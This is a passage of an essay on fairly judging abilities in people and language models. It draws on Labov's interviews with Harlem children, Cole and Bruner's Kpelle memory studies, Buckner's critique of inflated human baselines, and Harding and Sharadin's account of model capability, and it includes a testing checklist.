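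A comparison between people and models can also be unfair if only one side has had practice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over nested sentences such as "The dogs that the man who the girls know owns bark." The verb "owns" has to match "man", but "girls" is closer, so it is easy to write "own" by mistake. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no help. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

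As with GPT-4's sums in base 8, the examples probably helped the models use an ability they already had more than they taught them a new one. The people had also practised, so giving the models examples made the comparison fairer, even if the models learned something from them. But it is hard to know how many examples are equivalent to a person's training session.

Researchers can also be careless about the human side of the comparison. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) argues that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human ability. Researchers can also underestimate human ability. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) mention a claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images, although the study had tested only one person. They recommend giving people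 and machines matching problems, running a small trial first to check that people understand the task, and reporting how much people's scores vary.

### A checklist for testers

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, because a problem there can make the others unnecessary.

| Step | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-mark a sample of both rejected and accepted answers | Many rejected answers are right | The marking is at fault |
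| 2. Explain the task, with practice items, until people understand | They still don't understand | The test can't yet measure the ability |
| 3. Give a control task without the reasoning | They fail it | The format is an obstacle, though the ability may also be missing |
| 4. Give the same people new problems in a familiar format | They succeed | They have the ability but don't apply it in the unfamiliar format |
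| | They fail | The ability may be missing, or both formats may share an obstacle |
| 5. Change one feature at a time between the two formats | Scores fall sharply at one step | That feature is the likely obstacle |
| | Scores fall gradually | Several features matter, or the ability is tied to familiar cases |
| 6. Give both formats to a group with the opposite experience | The better group changes with the format | Experience with the format explains part of the gap |
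| | One group does better in both | The groups may differ in ability, or in something both formats require |
| 7. Test for biased questions and invariance | A few questions are biased | Those questions need replacing |
| | Loadings match but intercepts don't | Gains are comparable, but averages aren't |
| 8. Offer help that contains none of the solution | Scores rise well above those of an unhelped group | The ability was probably already there |
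| | Several unrelated kinds of help fail | The ability is probably missing |

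## When does failing to transfer count as lacking the ability?

After all these checks, a tester may know exactly when a child succeeds and fails, but not whether to say that the child has the ability. Some researchers would say so if the child succeeds in at least one setting, while others would wait until the child succeeds in new ones.

In the 1960s, many American educational psychologists thought that poor Black children did badly at school because they heard too little language at home. One of them, Carl Bereiter, reported that four-year-olds in Urbana, Illinois, could not ask questions or make statements, and decided to teach them as if they had no language. Labov (1970) replied in *The logic of nonstandard English* that ordinary test situations can't measure a child's competence.

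Labov's best-known evidence, described in *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence*, is a pair of interviews with Leon, an eight-year-old in Harlem. The interviewer, Clarence Robins, was a Black man who had grown up in Harlem and knew the local boys well. He asked Leon whether he had ever been in a fight, been hit or hit anyone. Leon answered almost every question with "Nope".

For the next interview, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, Gregory. He sat on the floor so that he no longer towered over the boys, and he introduced rude words and taboo topics to show that nobody would get into trouble. Leon and Gregory now had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other.

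Labov argues that Leon's silence was a sensible defence, because a child alone with an adult has reason to fear that any answer will count against him. Asking every child the same question therefore doesn't give every child the same test, since some may take the question as a trap rather than a request for information.

The second interview refutes the claim that Leon had no language, since nobody can hold a fluent conversation without it. It shows less about his other abilities. Robins changed several things at once, including the topic, and trading jokes with a friend takes different skills from explaining how something works.

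Labov's evidence about reasoning comes from Larry, a 15-year-old who argued that nobody goes to heaven. In Labov's reconstruction, Larry argued that people picture God so differently that nobody really knows God exists, and that without God there would be no heaven. The argument has a gap, because God could exist without anyone knowing it. But Larry was plainly drawing conclusions from hypothetical statements. Psychologists who called such children's speech "non-logical" would not have expected him to do that.

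Labov accepted that these children might still have to learn some of the skills they needed at school, such as precise spelling, the use of abstract symbols and how to state the meaning of a word.

### In how many situations can someone use a skill?

Cole and Bruner accepted Labov's criticism of the tests but denied that it proved equal competence, because one group may be able to use a skill in many more situations than another. A child who argues very well with friends might still be unable to discuss a hypothetical plan with a stranger.

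They also describe a child who has a skill but expects punishment for using it. They write that such a child is anyone's equal in an absolute sense, but "in everyday encounters, he is not up to the task." School administrators could also be at a disadvantage, and those who had to debate skilled speakers from poor neighbourhoods often found them formidable.

One of their examples shows how the question about situations can make a diagnosis more precise. Researchers read Kpelle rice farmers a list of 20 words from four familiar categories five times, and asked them to recall it each time. The farmers remembered about 9 to 11 words and barely improved. Americans above fifth grade remembered more and improved a lot. Offering the farmers rewards, showing them the objects or giving them more tries made little difference. But when the researchers put the same items into folk stories or explicitly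 grouped them, the farmers remembered far more.

The researchers concluded that the farmers lacked specific skills for remembering unconnected items out of context. That is more informative than saying their memory was good or bad, and a teacher can use it to decide what to teach.

It is much harder to compare the whole range of situations in which two groups can use a skill. Cole and Bruner admit that psychologists knew almost nothing about which situations people met in daily life. Without that knowledge, a researcher who samples mostly classrooms and offices will find that schooled people have the wider range, and one who samples farms may find the opposite.

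### Is applying knowledge part of having it?

Cole and Bruner wanted psychological theories to include rules for applying skills as well as the skills themselves. A stricter view is that part of having knowledge is being able to apply it in new settings. On this view, a child who can share out sweets but can't divide anything else doesn't yet understand division. Millière and Rathkopf take a similar view of machines. They deny that a stored table of sums amounts to an ability to add, because they think the machine needs a method that works on new cases.

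The view that failing to transfer means lacking the ability is convincing when someone has learned only a narrow rule. A seller who has memorised the prices of up to ten coconuts can't price 11, because the seller has no general method to transfer. The view is less convincing when someone knows a general method but doesn't notice that it applies. Many students who had read the story about the general needed a hint to solve the tumour problem, but the hint worked only because they already knew the method.

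Those students failed to notice that the story was relevant, though, and noticing is an ability too. Similarly, a doctor may know the right treatment but fail to help a patient because it doesn't come to mind. So a failure to transfer can come from lacking a different ability from the one the tester set out to measure.

Taken literally, the strict view also implies that nobody has any abilities, because it requires an ability to work in every setting and every skill fails in some. Even fluent speakers, for example, lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses.

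### Are critics fair to machines?

People may demand more transfer from a machine than from a person. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to compare other minds with an inflated picture of our own. Researchers have compared children sitting on a parent's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind a plastic screen, without accounting for the setting's effect on the children.

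Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. He counts a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one, because human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image-recognition systems, has 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories, or fewer than 700 per category on average. The two counts aren't really equivalent, since the baby's views all show one toy and are much less varied, but it is clearly wrong to count the baby's experience as a single example.

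Adults bring even more experience to a test. They can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character after seeing it once, but Buckner points out in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that they can do this only after long practice with other characters.

Buckner also distrusts the claim that a machine lacks "real" or "genuine" learning. One group of critics reserved "real learning" for learners who can prove what they have learned from formal definitions. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. Such critics are only choosing a strict definition, though they may seem to be reporting a fact about machines.

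However, Buckner explicitly sets aside the criticism that networks transfer poorly to very different tasks, treating it as an open question. The argument is therefore a good reason to test people as strictly as machines, but not a reason to excuse a machine that fails a fair test of transfer.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways to underestimate a language model. "Auxiliary oversight" is overlooking that a failure may have a cause other than a missing ability. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a method as not real competence because people don't use it. A teacher would make much the same mistake by rejecting a child market seller's correct answer because the child hadn't used the written method.

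Besides auxiliary task demands, they list two kinds of factor that can hide a model's ability. A computational bottleneck limits how much work the model can do on the main problem, much as a ban on pen and paper limits a student. In mechanistic interference, another process inside the model disrupts a method that works, as in the network that learned clock arithmetic.

They illustrate the bottleneck with a model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". After a few rounds of calculation the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". One sentence with two possible answers is weak evidence, but the researchers who built the model also found that extra rounds raised its scores on sets of reasoning problems.

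One objection is that interference only shows that the model's competence is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can sometimes isolate the working method from the process that disrupts it, so the method must exist. This reply works well for a small network that researchers can take apart, but it is harder to apply to a person or a commercial model. Also, someone who needs the right answer gains nothing from a method that the system keeps overriding.

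A tester also can't tell which factors are auxiliary without first deciding what the test is for. A one-minute limit is unfair in a test of mathematical understanding, but it may be part of a test of mental arithmetic.

### What would happen if the model tried?

Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed when it tried. Someone who can swim but is sitting on the beach hasn't failed to swim, because they aren't trying to.

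A model can "try" in their sense without having intentions, as long as its answer is best explained as an attempt at the task. Researchers can check this by changing the question. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is attempting the addition, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to say 57 to everything would get the original question right without adding, but it would fail the first check. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also say 57 at first, but it would probably fail the second.

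Harding and Sharadin then measure how often the model is right when it attempts an answer. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 problems and solves 38 of the other 40. Its ordinary score is 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Counting only attempts is a sensible way to treat Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to answer scrambled mathematics problems. But Harding and Sharadin warn that a few attempts on a narrow range of questions are weak evidence. The model might have refused exactly the problems it couldn't solve.

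The rule can also hide failures to transfer. In base 9, 45 + 28 is 74, and in base 11 it is 72. A model that answers 73 in both cases is evidently adding in base 10. By Harding and Sharadin's test, it isn't trying to add in base 9, so its wrong answers don't count against its ability to do so. If it occasionally switched to base 9 and got those sums right, it could have a perfect record. But failing to switch is the weakness that the altered task was meant to reveal. Researchers therefore need to report how often a model tries as well as how often it succeeds when it tries.

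Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. If a filter blocks every harmful answer a model writes, the model can still produce such answers, but the product people use can't. Conversely, someone who has memorised every vase in an auction house can spot the forgeries there without being able to spot forgeries in general.

### Can anyone disprove a claim of hidden ability?

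Harding and Sharadin count a model as having an ability if it succeeds under some set of conditions. To show that a model lacks the ability, a tester would have to rule out every set, which is impossible. Cole and Bruner face the same difficulty when they write that negative evidence is "mute" about underlying capacity, because a different situation might still reveal it.

Critics can fairly object that this makes claims of competence untestable. A claim that a child has an ability predicts success only if nothing else interferes. When the child fails, a defender can always say that something interfered. If the child then fails in an easier format, the defender can blame that format too. No result can count against the claim, so we can no longer use it to predict what the child will do.

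Sceptics can do the same by attributing each success to memory, luck or a shortcut, and then asking for a harder test. Millière and Rathkopf conclude in an earlier version of their paper that successes and failures are both "only defeasible evidence", meaning that later findings can overturn what they seem to show. That is true, but it doesn't give a criterion for when to stop explaining results away.

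A better answer is to make the excuse testable. Anyone who blames the test has to name the demand they think interfered before seeing the new results, remove it without giving away the solution, and predict who will improve and on which questions. A prediction that these people will succeed once they have a reason to accept the premises could be proved wrong, unlike the vague claim that something about the test got in the way.

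The planet prompt passed this kind of test because Scribner's theory implied that it would help, and it did. Gay and Cole suspected that the strange figures on the Kpelle cards were a problem, but that explanation failed the test because familiar pictures made no real difference.

Defenders can also test whether a demand explains a failure by adding that demand to a task people already pass. If an unfamiliar machine causes people to fail a hard problem, adding it to an easy problem should lower their scores. If their scores don't drop, the machine is a poor explanation for the failure.

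Sceptics should accept the same rules. Someone who thinks a model has memorised its answers should say beforehand which changes to the questions will make it fail. Harding and Sharadin similarly want researchers to settle on their test for "trying" in advance, so that they can't decide afterwards that the model wasn't trying whenever it answered wrongly.

None of this can prove that an ability is absent, because an untried format might always reveal it. But someone who maintains that the ability exists, and whose predictions keep failing, can only claim that some unknown format would work. Teachers and developers don't have to rely on that claim when they plan lessons or release models.

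### Someone who reasons only about familiar things

Suppose a farmer draws valid conclusions about rice, debts and neighbours, but declines to answer when the premises describe bears in a distant country. The table applies the arguments above to this case, though none of these writers discusses it in this form.

| View | If the farmer succeeds once the bears are on another planet | If no change of setting or wording helps |
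|---|---|---|
| Labov | The farmer can reason, and the original test was at fault | The right situation may not have been found |
| Cole and Bruner | The farmer can reason, but in fewer situations than some people | The underlying ability is uncertain, but the narrow range still matters |
| Applying knowledge is part of having it | The farmer has only part of the ability | The farmer lacks the ability |
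| Harding and Sharadin | The farmer can reason, having succeeded when trying | If the farmer tries and fails, the ability is missing, but if the farmer keeps declining, we don't know |

In the middle column, everyone can agree that the farmer will reason about strange bears with the prompt and decline to without it. They disagree only about whether "able to reason" should include reasoning unprompted, so no further experiment would favour one view over another. It is clearer to drop the phrase and say that the farmer can draw the conclusion but doesn't set experience aside without a reason. Kroupin and colleagues avoided a similar quarrel by describing what children did on the card test without calling it a failure.

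In the last column, the question is still open. If Labov's argument is right, a better situation should bring success, while someone who thinks the ability is missing expects another failure. The two sides can agree on a situation, such as a conversation with a trusted friend, and see which prediction holds.

Researchers can also test whether the farmer has one general method or a separate habit for each familiar topic. They could combine facts about rice and debts in ways the farmer has never met, or tell a story about neighbours with invented names. If the farmer still reasons correctly, a general method is the better explanation, and the farmer probably fails on the bear problem because of trouble accepting its premises. If the farmer reasons incorrectly, they may have succeeded earlier because they already knew the answers.

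How often a model must succeed before we say it has an ability depends on our purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that a single success at something harmful, such as producing hate speech, may be worrying, whereas someone who relies on a model for everyday work needs it to succeed nearly every time.
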